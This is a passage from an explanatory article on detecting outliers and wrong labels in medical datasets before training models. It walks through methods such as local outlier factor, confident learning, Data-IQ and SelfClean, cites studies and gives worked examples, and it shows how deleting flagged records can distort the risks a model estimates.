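The local outlier factor measures how crowded a record's surroundings are compared with those of its neighbours. The algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours of each record and measures the distance to each of them. If that distance is shorter than the neighbour's own distance to its kth neighbour, the algorithm uses the longer distance instead, which stops tiny gaps from dominating. The record's local density is 1 divided by the average of these distances. The factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the record's own, so it is about 1 for an ordinary record and much higher for an isolated one.

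| Temperature | z-score | Median-based score | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| 37.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 37.5 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 1.2 |
| 98.6 | 2.0 | 118.5 | 0.78 | 164 |

Both algorithms do well here, but they depend on errors being rare. If two more patients had Fahrenheit readings, 98.4 and 98.8, the three errors would be one another's neighbours. The local outlier factor of the 98.6 would drop to 1.3, and its isolation score would drop to 0.54, slightly below that of the ordinary 36.5. The median-based score of the 98.6 would still be 59.

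In *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records*, Estiri, Klann and Murphy (2019) searched laboratory results from two Boston hospitals for implausible values by grouping similar values and flagging very small groups. For 39 of the 41 tests that had any implausible values, the method could find more than 85% of them. For one test of troponin, a marker of heart damage, it found about 5%. That test had more than 39,000 implausible values, presumably from a systematic fault, so they were too common to stand out.

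Both algorithms also need someone to decide how many records to flag. Jarmakovica (2025), in *Machine learning-based strategies for improving healthcare data quality*, applied them to 768 diabetes records. The isolation forest flagged 78 records and the local outlier factor 115, together about 20% of the dataset. Jarmakovica then corrected or excluded the flagged records, though it seems unlikely that all of them were errors.

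### What flagged records turn out to be

The best evidence comes from studies that checked flagged values against other data. *Validity of the WHO cutoffs for biologically implausible values* (2015) did this for 26,480 American children and adolescents in a national survey. World Health Organization limits flagged 186 of them for a very high weight or body mass index. All but one also had an arm and a waist circumference above the 95th percentile for their age and sex, so nearly all the flagged values were probably right. When everyone flagged by the limits was excluded, the measured prevalence of obesity fell by about half a percentage point, and by 1.7% among non-Hispanic Black participants.

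The survey's staff had verified extreme values as they recorded them, so few errors were left to find. Routine records should contain more errors, but Freedman, Lawman and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence and validity of high, biologically implausible values*, reached a similar conclusion from data on 8.8 million low-income children aged two to four. The limits flagged 2.7% of measurements, 95% of them for being too high. Among children examined more than once, most of those flagged for a high weight or body mass index were above the limit again at their next examination. A typing error would rarely recur, although a wrong date of birth would, because the limits depend on age.

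Spleen measurements gave a more even mix. Vasilev, Pamova and colleagues (2025), in *Outliers and anomalies in training and testing datasets for AI-powered morphometry*, had three radiologists measure the spleen on CT scans of 197 patients, then ran several detection methods on the results. An expert radiologist reviewed the 32 outliers and found four entry errors, 15 measurement errors and 13 truly abnormal spleens:

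| Method | Entry errors found (of 4) | Measurement errors found (of 15) | Real anomalies flagged (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| z-score | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Isolation forest | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One-class support vector machine | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Autoencoder | 4 | 9 | 8 |

The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the bulk of the data, and the autoencoder is a neural network that flags records it cannot reconstruct from a compressed version. These two methods found the most errors and flagged the most real anomalies. Vasilev and colleagues rejected the local outlier factor because it flagged 99 of the 197 patients, but their reported settings put the expected share of outliers at half the records.

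They also report that a program for outlining the spleen failed on the 13 abnormal spleens. Its thickness measurements fell within the radiologists' range for only one of them, and its diameter measurements for three. But across the whole dataset, only about 18% of its thickness measurements and 22% of its diameter measurements were within range, so the test doesn't show that abnormal spleens were harder for it.

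Unusual costs in billing records can also have causes other than coding errors. *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System* describes a Korean hospital's screening system. Coders checked 134 cases flagged for unusual costs and found a coding error in 17. The other 87% were expensive for some other reason.

Even a very specific method produces many false alarms when errors are rare. In the tests that Estiri and colleagues studied, an average of 0.0576% of values were implausible, or 5,760 in ten million. A method that wrongly flags 0.1% of correct values would produce about 10,000 false alarms in the same ten million. The study used plausibility limits to decide which values were implausible, so some of those values may have been real.

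### Poor images and misspelled notes

An image can be an outlier because of its quality or its content. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoQC, a set of tools developed and tested on images from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC standardises each image, removes text and markers that a model might use as a shortcut, and proposes a subset of images for manual review or exclusion.

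Its quality score correctly passed 96.7% of acceptable images but detected only 34.0% of the poor ones. Nearly all the missed images had scratches or missing pixels. Without those images, sensitivity was 100%, so the score worked for blur and low contrast but not for these other defects. During automatic repair, the tool painted over part of the lungs in about 0.5% of images because of jewellery or metal on clothing.

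Developers could not rely on the information stored with the images to tell which ones belonged. Only 56.5% of the file descriptions stated the view, and 2.9% of those would have led a developer to classify a side view as frontal.

In text, the counterpart of an outlier is an unfamiliar word, which may be a misspelling or a medical term. Sarwar, Yepes and Cavedon (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation*, used the language model Mixtral to find misspelled words and missing spaces in notes from Australian care homes. Mixtral estimated an error rate of 7.5%, but it also marked correct terms and abbreviations such as "perianal" and "obs" as mistakes, and reported the misspelling "angly" in a note that contained "angry".

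They then added errors to between 5% and 20% of the words in cleaner notes from 35,774 intensive-care patients and trained models to predict death in hospital. Performance barely changed when fewer than 10% of the words had errors and declined more clearly above that level. Correcting the care-home notes changed the AUC for predicting falls and depression by only 0.002 to 0.004. For these tasks, correcting spelling brings little benefit and might delete rare medical terms. Both experiments tested only spelling errors, so their results don't cover other errors, such as a correctly spelled note about the wrong patient.

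### Safe, borderline, rare and outlier

Whether a record is unusual also depends on its outcome. Napierala and Stefanowski (2015), in *Types of minority class examples and their influence on learning classifiers*, sort the records of the rarer class by how many of their five nearest neighbours share that class:

| Neighbours of the same class | Type |
|---|---|
| 5 or 4 | Safe |
| 3 or 2 | Borderline |
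| 1 | Rare, if that neighbour is similarly isolated; otherwise borderline |
| 0 | Outlier |

Rare records are isolated pairs or triples, while outliers are single isolated records. Napierala and Stefanowski argue that nobody should automatically remove or relabel outliers from the rarer class. When a dataset contains few patients with a disease, an outlier may be a patient with a real form of it that the hospital has seen only once. They are more willing to remove or relabel outliers from the common class, because a lone record of a patient without the disease among patients who have it is more likely to be noise.

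In the blood-marker example, nearly all of the eight patients who deteriorated despite a normal marker would be outliers, since about 99% of their neighbours stayed well. Deleting them would lower the observed risk in the normal group from 1% to almost zero. The model would then predict almost no risk for patients with a normal marker, and if the hospital also deleted outliers from its test data, testing would not reveal the mistake.

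Napierala and Stefanowski applied the typology to 26 datasets. The shares below come from a variant that counts neighbours within a set distance and gives closer ones more weight. The last two columns show the sensitivity of a decision tree and of a support vector machine:

| Dataset | Safe | Borderline | Rare | Outlier | Tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 91% | 6% | 0% | 3% | 90% | 91% |
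| Hepatitis | 14% | 64% | 9% | 14% | 43% | 52% |
| Survival after breast cancer surgery | 15% | 56% | 16% | 12% | 41% | 1% |
| Cleveland heart disease | 7% | 30% | 13% | 50% | 24% | 9% |

Trees and rule-based methods did best on datasets with many rare and outlying records, while the support vector machine often missed the rarer class entirely. The support vector machine used the same settings on every dataset, and tuning it for each one helped in some cases.

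They take the large numbers of outliers as a sign that these records cannot all be noise, but class overlap could also explain the numbers. The rarer class makes up 11.6% of the Cleveland data. If the features carried no information, a record from that class would have five neighbours from the other class 54% of the time (0.884⁵). Half the class are outliers, which is close to that figure, so many of these patients may not belong to rare subtypes. Whatever the explanation, deleting outliers automatically would remove half of the patients the model is supposed to find.

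Gamberger (1999) applied noise filters to records of coronary artery disease, and doctors found that the flagged cases were a mixture of real errors and atypical patients. *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers use the same kind of algorithm to look for rare conditions.

### Why somebody has to look

Gross errors left in the data also do harm, so keeping every outlier is not a solution. One Fahrenheit reading erased the relation between temperature and heart rate. *Impact of measurement and recording errors on apparent prevalence of obesity* notes that wrong weights and heights can also affect clinical decisions directly. A model that calculates a dose from a child's weight would carry an error in the weight into the dose.

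The choice is easier if analysts treat the value and the patient separately. They can change the 98.6 to 37.0, since converting it from Fahrenheit to Celsius gives an ordinary temperature. They can mark a blood pressure of 3,000 as missing and keep the rest of the patient's record. Only records that don't belong in the dataset, such as the side-view X-ray, have to be removed. For doubtful values, the growth-chart program of the CDC, the US public health agency, adds a warning flag and leaves the original number unchanged. Analysts can then run their model with and without the flagged values. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* (2026) kept 20 children with implausible body mass indexes in its main analysis and removed them in a second one.

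Vasilev and colleagues want a medical expert to decide whether to keep, replace or exclude each flagged measurement, and Selby and colleagues also consider radiologists essential to quality control. No hospital can review 10,000 false alarms per laboratory test, so software has to handle the impossible values and shorten the list. Comparing each value with the patient's own history helps. In US veterans' records, *A statistical quality assessment method for longitudinal observations* found errors in height and weight more accurately with this comparison than with fixed limits.

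A reviewer needs more than the suspicious number to tell an error from a rare patient. The children's arm measurements settled the question in the national survey, and the original scans settled it for the spleens. For the four patients with very low markers, a clinician could look for a repeat test or a note about the blood sample. The clinician could also consider their outcomes. If the values were typing errors that occurred at random, each patient would have had about a 10% chance of deteriorating, and the chance of all four deteriorating would have been about 1 in 10,000.

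## How can defective records be found before training?

To find wrong labels, analysts train trial models before the final one and look for patients whose recorded label gets a low probability from these models. A search for extreme values misses most wrong labels.

Several examples below use the decision tree from the blood-marker hospital. The tree predicts a risk of 1.5% for patients with normal or very low marker values, 40% for those with raised values and 100% for those with high values.

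### Instance hardness

Instance hardness is one minus the average probability that several algorithms give to a patient's recorded label. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the records into, for example, five parts. Train each algorithm on four of them and use it to predict the fifth, until every record has a prediction from every algorithm.
2. For each record, note the probability that each algorithm gave to the recorded label.
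3. Average these probabilities and subtract the result from 1.

Suppose the hospital recorded a patient as having deteriorated, and seven algorithms gave that outcome probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The average is 20%, so the record's hardness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The predictions have to come from models that did not train on the record, because a flexible model could have memorised its label.

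Using several algorithms keeps any one algorithm's weakness from dominating the score, but an average can hide disagreement. Suppose four of the seven algorithms give patients with very low marker levels a risk of 1.5%, as the tree does, while the other three estimate a separate risk for each marker level and give these patients 100%. The hardness of these patients is then 0.56, close to the 0.60 of a patient with a raised marker who deteriorated. All seven algorithms give the raised group a risk of 40%, and no better estimate exists. In the very low group, three algorithms are right and four are badly wrong, which an analyst would notice only by looking at the seven probabilities separately.

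Cardoso, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, keep more of this information by borrowing a method for analysing exams, item response theory. They treat models as pupils and records as questions. A model of ability θ classifies a record correctly with probability

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability a model needs, the discrimination a is how sharply the record separates good models from weak ones, and c is the chance of a lucky guess. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.2, a weak model (ability θ = 0) is right about 30% of the time and a strong one (θ = 2) about 90%. With a = −2, the two figures swap. If better models get a record wrong more often, its label is suspect, although the study did not check whether such labels were wrong.

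Cardoso and his co-authors instead used the scores to divide four medical datasets into training and test sets. On liver disease data, models trained on the records with the highest guessing values were about 50% accurate, compared with about 71% when both sets contained a mixture. Cardoso's team takes this as a sign that unpredictable records harm training. But training on the records with the lowest guessing values gave 51%, so the mismatch between the two sets may have caused the drop.

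### Confident learning

A 60% probability of the opposite outcome is weak evidence of a wrong label if the model often gives such probabilities to correctly labelled patients. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, therefore set a separate threshold for each class. Like instance hardness, their method starts from predictions for records that the model did not train on:

1. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all records with that label. This average is the threshold.
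2. Compare each record's probability for every class with that class's threshold.
3. If the record reaches the threshold for a class other than its own label, flag it as probably belonging to that class. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.

In the blood-marker example, the tree gives the 100 patients who deteriorated an average 45% probability of deterioration, and the other 900 an average 94% probability of staying well. It gives patients with a raised marker who deteriorated a 60% probability of staying well. This is below 94%, so the method doesn't flag them. A simple 50% cut-off would have flagged all 72 of these patients.

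The 12 patients who deteriorated with a normal or very low marker had a predicted 98.5% probability of staying well, so the method flags all 12 labels, although they are correct. The method also estimates the total number of wrong labels by scaling up from the records that reached a threshold. Of the 100 recorded deteriorations, 28 reached a threshold, and 12 of those reached the one for staying well. Applying that proportion to all 100 gives an estimate of 43 wrong labels, when there are none.

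Adding some real errors makes the results worse. If the hospital wrongly recorded 16 healthy patients from the normal group as having deteriorated, the threshold for deterioration would fall to 39.5%. The raised group's risk of 40% would then be just above the threshold, so the method would flag all 108 patients in that group who stayed well. It would flag 136 records in total, including the 16 with wrong labels. With more features, patients would have different predicted risks, and a small change in the threshold would not flag so many at once, but the method would still flag correct records along with wrong ones where the classes overlap.

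Northcutt and his co-authors prove that the method can find label errors exactly under certain conditions. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, as when annotators mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs. In the ideal case, the predicted probabilities also depend only on the true class, which rules out overlap between classes. Some of their findings show that it can be unclear whether a label is wrong. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile", but a missile is also a projectile.

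### Data-IQ

*Data-IQ* (2022) presents a way to separate ambiguous patients from those whose label looks wrong. It follows a model through training and, after each pass through the data, notes the probability p that the model gives to the patient's recorded label. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, set out the two averages it uses, one of p and one of p(1 − p). The second is largest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. Three invented patients show how they work:

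| Patient | p after each of five passes | Average p | Average p(1 − p) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.117 | Easy |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0.40, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.245 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.117 | Hard |

The model comes to assign a high probability to patient A's label and an equally low one to patient C's. For patient B, the probability stays close to 50%. An earlier method, Data Maps, uses the variance of p over the passes instead of p(1 − p). By that measure, patient B looks the most stable of the three, with a variance of 0.005 compared with 0.017 for the others, because p hardly changes.

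A network trained on the hospital's records should come to predict a risk of about 40% for every patient with a raised marker. The value of p(1 − p) is then about 0.24 whether or not the patient deteriorated, so Data-IQ classes the whole group as ambiguous. This is an advantage over instance hardness, which gives patients in this group who deteriorated a higher score than those who stayed well.

Tracking the model from the start of training also helps to find wrong labels that the network memorises late, because the average includes the early passes, when the network gave those labels a low probability. Most of the useful variation appears early, and Seedat and colleagues got similar rankings from 10 and 20 passes.

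### Influence values

A record can be hard to predict and still improve the model. Influence values measure this directly, by asking how the model's error on a separate validation set would change if the record were missing:

influence = validation loss without the record − validation loss with it

A positive value means that the record helps. Suppose that a branch of a tree contains ten training patients, one of whom deteriorated, so everyone in it gets a risk of 10%. Without that patient, the risk would be 0%. If the loss is the average squared difference between risk and outcome, her influence depends on the ten validation patients in the same branch:

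| Validation patients | Loss with the record | Loss without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None deteriorated | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| One deteriorated | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.01 |

The same record looks harmful in the first case and useful in the second. A validation set with carefully checked labels can help distinguish a mistake from a rare patient, because it contains information that the training records lack. But if it contains no patients of that rare kind, it can make a valuable record look worthless.

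Calculating these values exactly for 1,000 records means training the model 1,000 more times. For models with smooth formulas, such as logistic regression, there is a shortcut:

influence ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here n is the number of training records, gᵢ is the slope of record i's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and g is the slope of the validation loss. H describes how the average training loss curves around the fitted parameters. The product estimates how far the parameters would move if record i were removed, and whether that would raise or lower the validation loss.

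Removing one record at a time can't measure the value of a group. If a model estimates a separate risk for the four patients with very low markers, removing any one of them leaves three who all deteriorated, so the estimate remains 100% and each patient has an influence of zero. Without all four, the model might use the overall risk of about 10%, and its squared error for the next such patient would be about 0.8. Data Shapley averages a record's effect over training sets of many sizes, which would give each of the four a value of about 0.2, but it requires a huge number of training runs. Seedat and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier work had found it impractical for image datasets with more than 1,000 records.

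### Checking image collections with SelfClean

Image collections have a further problem, which is that nobody can easily compare every picture with every other. A set of 10,000 images contains about 50 million pairs. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, describe SelfClean, a tool that ranks images so that a person can inspect the most suspicious ones first. It trains a network on the collection without using the labels, by teaching it to recognise different crops and colourings of the same picture. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and SelfClean measures the distance between these lists on a scale from 0 to 1. It then applies three rules:

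- To find near-duplicates, it ranks all pairs of images by distance, closest first.
- To find off-topic images, it starts with each image as its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. Images that join the rest late, alone or in a small group, are suspicious.
- To find label errors, it compares the distance to the nearest image with the same label (s) with the distance to the nearest image with a different label (d), and calculates d² / (s² + d²). Low scores are suspicious.

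If an image is 0.3 away from its nearest neighbour with the same label and 0.1 away from its nearest neighbour with a different label, its score is 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.1. But the only picture of a rare disease in a collection can easily get a low score too, because it has no close neighbour with the same label.

Gröger and colleagues inserted artificial defects at a rate of 5% into a set of skin photographs and a set of X-rays. The table gives SelfClean's average precision, which is 100% if all the defects come first in the ranking. For off-topic images and label errors, a random ranking would score about 5%. For near-duplicates, it would score almost zero, because very few of the possible pairs of images are near-duplicates.

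| Inserted defect | Skin photographs | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated X-ray images | 100% | 53% |
| Strongly blurred images | 33% | 100% |
| Rotated, resized or blurred copies | 51% | 0.4% |
| Copies with watermarks or rulers, set in a collage | 48% | 17% |
| Random wrong labels | 14% | 88% |
| Wrong labels that favour common classes | 21% | 86% |

SelfClean did better than competing methods, including confident learning, in most of these tests, but the results varied enormously. Wrong labels stand out in the X-rays because the labels name parts of the body, which look very different from one another. They are harder to find in the skin photographs because skin diseases often look alike and there were fewer than 700 photographs to learn from. Duplicate X-rays are also hard to identify, because X-rays are so standardised that images of different patients can resemble copies. A hospital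 therefore can't assume that a tool that works on one kind of image will work on another.

SelfClean's estimate that up to 16% of the images in some benchmarks have a defect mostly reflects duplicates. Its automatic mode estimated that near-duplicates made up 14.8% of Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of skin photographs, while off-topic images and label errors each made up less than 1%. The estimated share of near-duplicates was 5.4% in ISIC-2019, another skin dataset, and 3.9% in PatchCamelyon, which contains tissue images.

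For CheXpert the estimate was below 1%, even though its training labels came from software. This kind of check probably misses systematic mistakes, because if the software gives the same wrong label to many similar images, each of them has close neighbours that share its label.

People who checked the rankings for four datasets confirmed significantly more defects among the top 50 images than among 50 random ones in nine of 12 comparisons. Gröger and colleagues estimate that the ranking reduces inspection work by a factor of five to 50. They warn that a flagged image may show a rare disease, or a patient whom the hospital deliberately photographed more than once, and that nobody should treat a flag as advice to delete the image.

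### The same lesion in training and test data

Near-duplicates do the most harm when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test data. The model can then score well by recognising a near-copy of an image it was trained on. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, found this fault in DermaMNIST, a popular benchmark of skin images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Its 10,015 images come from a collection called HAM10000 and show only 7,470 different lesions, because many lesions appear several times, at different angles or magnifications.

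HAM10000 gives each lesion an identifier, but the images in DermaMNIST were divided without using it, so the training and test sets had 641 lesions in common, an overlap of 886 images. Another 332 lesions appeared in both the training set and the validation set, which developers use to choose between models. Abhishek and his co-authors corrected this by moving all images of a shared lesion into the training set, which made the test set smaller.

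The researchers then checked the identifiers. They used a program called fastdup to calculate the similarity of all 50 million pairs of images, and looked at those among the 1,000 most similar pairs that supposedly showed different lesions. In 18 pairs, both images showed the same lesion. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so few others are likely to remain. Seven of the 18 had one image in the training set and the other in a different set.

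Fitzpatrick17k has no official test set, so each developer must create one. If a developer puts a random 80% of the images in the training set, and a test image has one duplicate, that duplicate has an 80% chance of being in the training set. Gröger and colleagues trace many duplicates in such collections to websites that used the same illustration. Abhishek and colleagues also found wrong labels in Fitzpatrick17k.

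Their audit of DermaMNIST found another fault. The benchmark's creators also tested models on larger images of 224 by 224 pixels, which they had made by enlarging the tiny ones instead of going back to the originals. No ranking could have revealed this fault, because ranking methods look for records that differ from the rest and it affected every image.

### High scores with different causes

For patients, the most important limitation is that a high score can mean a wrong label, an unusual patient or an ambiguous one. Suppose that one of the eight recorded deteriorations in the normal group of the blood-marker example is a clerical mistake. With the tree's predictions, the methods would treat the patients as follows:

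| Patient recorded as having deteriorated | Hardness | Confident learning | Data-IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal marker, actually stayed well | 0.99 | Flagged | Hard |
| Normal marker, really deteriorated | 0.99 | Flagged | Hard |
| Very low marker, really deteriorated | 0.99 | Flagged | Hard |
| Raised marker, really deteriorated | 0.60 | Not flagged | Ambiguous |

Data-IQ and confident learning both separate the raised group from the others, so they can help distinguish overlap from the other causes. A search for isolated records would find the very low group. But the records in the first two rows have the same marker level and the same label, so no calculation on these records alone can tell the two rows apart.

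Benchmarks have largely avoided this problem by inserting one known defect into a dataset and counting how much of it a method finds. In *Data Quality Toolkit*, Gupta, Patel and colleagues (2021) present IBM software with separate detectors for wrong labels and overlap. They added 10% random label errors to 35 public datasets, and their label detector was 5–15% more precise than Cleanlab, the software version of confident learning, while finding about as many of the errors. Their overlap detector had an average precision above 80% and found more than 90% of the overlapping records they inserted into 19 datasets. Because they tested each detector only on its own defect, the results do not show how often the label detector wrongly flags overlapping records.

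Seedat and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing 13 detection methods in more than 14,000 experiments. They distinguish wrong labels from two kinds of unusual record. The first kind doesn't belong in the dataset, such as a child's record in a dataset of adults, and the hospital may want to remove it. The second kind is rare but does belong, such as the record of a young man with prostate cancer, and the hospital may need more records like it.

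Most of the experiments used handwritten digits and everyday photographs, which contain few natural label errors. Random wrong labels and unrelated images were the easiest defects to find. Rare but valid images and label errors that depended on the image were harder to find, and these two matter most in medicine. Methods that follow the model's output during training, including Data-IQ, did best overall and gave similar rankings when the researchers repeated the training. All the methods got worse as the share of defective records rose. The broad pattern was the same for chest X-rays whose labels several radiologists had checked.

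These experiments mostly tested whether a method could separate altered images from unaltered ones when only one type of defect was present. In a smaller test, Seedat and colleagues combined wrong labels with distorted images, and methods that had detected each defect well on its own still performed well. The methods only had to find the hard images, not identify what was wrong with them. Seedat and colleagues state that neither the methods nor their toolkit can identify which type of hardness a dataset contains. Their "rare" images were ordinary pictures that they had enlarged or shifted off-centre, which may be a poor imitation of a rare disease.

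### Why some COVID-19 patients are hard to classify

*Understanding the performance of machine learning models from data-to patient-level* (Valeriano, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) used hardness scores as a starting point for examining individual patients. The dataset covered 526 people with COVID-19 at a private hospital in Brazil. Half were severe cases, meaning they died within 14 days or stayed in hospital for at least 14. Seven algorithms predicted severity from age, sex and the first blood tests after admission. The researchers then compared the hardest and easiest tenth of each class, 26 patients per group.

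Two of the blood tests accounted for much of the difference. Severe COVID-19 usually lowers the share of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, and raises C-reactive protein (CRP), a marker of inflammation.

| Group | First blood tests | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, easy | Low lymphocytes, high CRP | Slow recovery, or death in 10 cases |
| Severe, hard | Normal lymphocytes, moderately high CRP | Got worse over the next few days |
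| Not severe, easy | High lymphocytes, low CRP | Left hospital early |
| Not severe, hard | Normal lymphocytes, high CRP | CRP fell quickly |

The hard patients were therefore mostly people whose condition changed direction after the first test. Their labels were probably correct, but the algorithms didn't have enough information to predict them. Valeriano and colleagues suggest adding the CRP value from the second day, or the number of days since the first symptoms, which the database did not contain. Deleting the hard patients would have removed the cases that showed which information was missing.

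They also report that women were harder to classify, since 35 of the 52 hard patients were women. But women were overrepresented among the easy patients too, making up 24 of those 52 and only about a third of the dataset. They suggest that a stronger immune response in women could explain the difficulty, but with groups this small that is only a possibility.

Three of the hard patients had ten nearest neighbours who all belonged to the other class. By that measure they were equally suspicious, but their later records told three different stories:

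| Patient | Recorded class | Share of the other class in the patient's tree branch | Later records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 49 | Severe | 72% | CRP rose quickly, and he stayed 17 days |
| Man, 63 | Severe | 47% | No entries for the last two days of a 15-day stay |
| Man, 53 | Not severe | 28% | High CRP at first, but he improved and left after 11 days |

The first man deteriorated unexpectedly and the third recovered unexpectedly, so their labels are correct. The second may have gone home on day 13. If so, the hospital's discharge date is wrong and he was not a severe case by the study's definition. A reviewer who checked the three men in order of their share in the table, highest first, would have started with one whose label is correct.

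An infectious disease specialist advised the researchers on how to build the dataset. The researchers propose that clinicians also decide whether to keep, correct or remove hard records, but do not report such a review. Because the hospital's data were anonymous and public, they could not ask the ward staff when the 63-year-old had left.

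## Does correcting or removing suspect records make a model more reliable?

A hospital with a list of suspect records can ask experts to check the labels, delete the records, or keep them and use a training method that tolerates some wrong labels. Suppose again that the example hospital wrongly recorded 16 healthy patients with a normal marker as having deteriorated. Together with the eight who really did, that makes 24 suspect records, all with the same high hardness score. The treatment decides what risk a model learns for this group:

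| Treatment | Recorded deteriorations | Apparent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the labels alone | 24 of 800 | 3% |
| Delete the 24 records | 0 of 776 | 0% |
| Check the 24 labels and correct them | 8 of 800 | 1% |

Only the third row gives the true risk. Deleting the records removes the 16 mistakes, but it also removes every patient from whom the model could learn that a normal marker doesn't rule out disease. Checking 24 charts takes an afternoon, but a large image collection can have thousands of suspect labels, so most research has gone into the automatic methods.

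### Why filtering often raises accuracy

Smith and colleagues tested filtering on 52 datasets from many fields. They removed training records with a hardness above 0.7, retrained nine algorithms and tested them on all the records, including the hard ones. Average accuracy across the nine algorithms rose on 45 datasets and fell on seven.

| Algorithm | Accuracy without filtering | Accuracy with filtering | Datasets better / worse |
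|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 79.0% | 82.1% | 38 / 11 |
| Neural network | 81.1% | 83.6% | 37 / 15 |
| Random forest | 81.6% | 83.1% | 36 / 16 |
| Decision tree | 80.1% | 81.5% | 41 / 9 |
| Average of all nine | 78.0% | 79.7% | 45 / 7 |

They also report that accuracy rose in at least 85% of the datasets for every algorithm, a figure that later papers quote. It comes from a different experiment, in which a search chose a separate filter for each dataset and algorithm. The search kept a change only if it raised accuracy, so the high success rate was partly a result of the search's design.

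Filtering can help even if every label is correct. In the raised group of the blood-marker example, a model that copies the outcome of one past patient is wrong 48% of the time. Removing everyone with a hardness above 0.5 would delete the 72 patients who deteriorated, so the model would predict that everyone stays well and be wrong 40% of the time. This may be why the nearest-neighbour method, which relies directly on individual records, gained the most in the table.

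Filtering can raise a model's overall accuracy but make it worse at predicting the rarer outcomes. One of the 52 datasets records where 90 patients went after surgery. A neural network was 55.6% accurate on it, and two older filters each raised this to 71.1%. But 64 of the 90 patients went to a general ward, so a rule that predicts a general ward for every patient is also 71.1% accurate.

Smith and his co-authors also tried keeping hard records but reducing their influence. A neural network normally learns to output 1 for a record's own class, but they subtracted the record's hardness from that target, so a record with a hardness of 0.6 had a target of 0.4. The network's average accuracy rose from 81.1% to 84.6%, one percentage point more than with deletion. The method still distorts risks. With true hardness values, the network's two outputs for the raised group would settle near 0.16 for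 deterioration and 0.36 for staying well, which implies a risk of 31% instead of 40%.

### Filtering the thousand patients

Many filters remove the same share of each class to keep the class proportions unchanged. Suppose all the labels are correct, a record's hardness is exactly one minus the true probability of its label, and the hospital deletes the hardest 10% of each class.

The filter deletes the hardest 10 of the 100 patients who deteriorated. These are all eight with a normal marker (hardness 0.99) and two of the next hardest, the 72 with a raised marker (0.60). It also deletes the hardest 90 of the 900 patients who stayed well, all from the 108 with a raised marker (0.40).

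| Marker | Deteriorated, before | Risk, before | Deteriorated, after | Risk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 4 of 4 | 100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Normal | 8 of 800 | 1% | 0 of 792 | 0% |
| Raised | 72 of 180 | 40% | 70 of 88 | 80% |
| High | 16 of 16 | 100% | 16 of 16 | 100% |
| All | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 90 of 900 | 10% |

The apparent risk doubles in the raised group and falls to zero in the normal group. The overall event rate is still 10%, so checking the average would not reveal the problem.

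At a threshold of 50%, the filtered model flags the raised group, as a model trained on balanced classes does. Filtering lowers accuracy on the original 1,000 patients from 92.0% to 88.4%. The unfiltered model with a lower threshold would flag the same patients and still report their risk as 40%. Filtering also raises the model's average confidence, the mean of the highest class probability it reports for each patient, from 92% to 96%, even though accuracy falls. If the hospital filtered its test data in the same way, the model would make only 18 errors in 900 patients, all false alarms, and would appear 98% accurate.

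The size and even the direction of the error depend on the filter:

| Filter | Apparent risk, normal group | Apparent risk, raised group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40% |
| Hardest 10% of each class | 0% | 80% |
| Hardest 20% of each class | 0% | 100% |
| Hardness above 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Hardness above 0.7 | 0% | 40% |

The filter keeps the very low group here only because the calculation uses the true risks. If the hardness scores came from the decision tree that merges these four patients with the normal group, they would get the same scores as the eight normal patients who deteriorated. A 10% filter would then delete ten of those twelve patients.

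Filtering works well on wrong labels where the classes separate cleanly and nearly all similar patients have the same outcome. If a clerk had mistakenly recorded one of the 16 patients with a high marker as having stayed well, the observed risk in that group would be 94%, and deleting the record would restore it to 100%. Where the classes overlap, filtering deletes correct records and distorts the estimated risk.

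Clinical datasets contain many records that look suspect but are correct. *Data-IQ* reports that the patients it classed as hard in several medical datasets, including one on COVID-19, were mostly severely ill patients who survived and less severely ill patients who died. It attributes these outcomes to chance. A model trained without these patients would learn that severity determines who survives.

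### Filtered models and new patients

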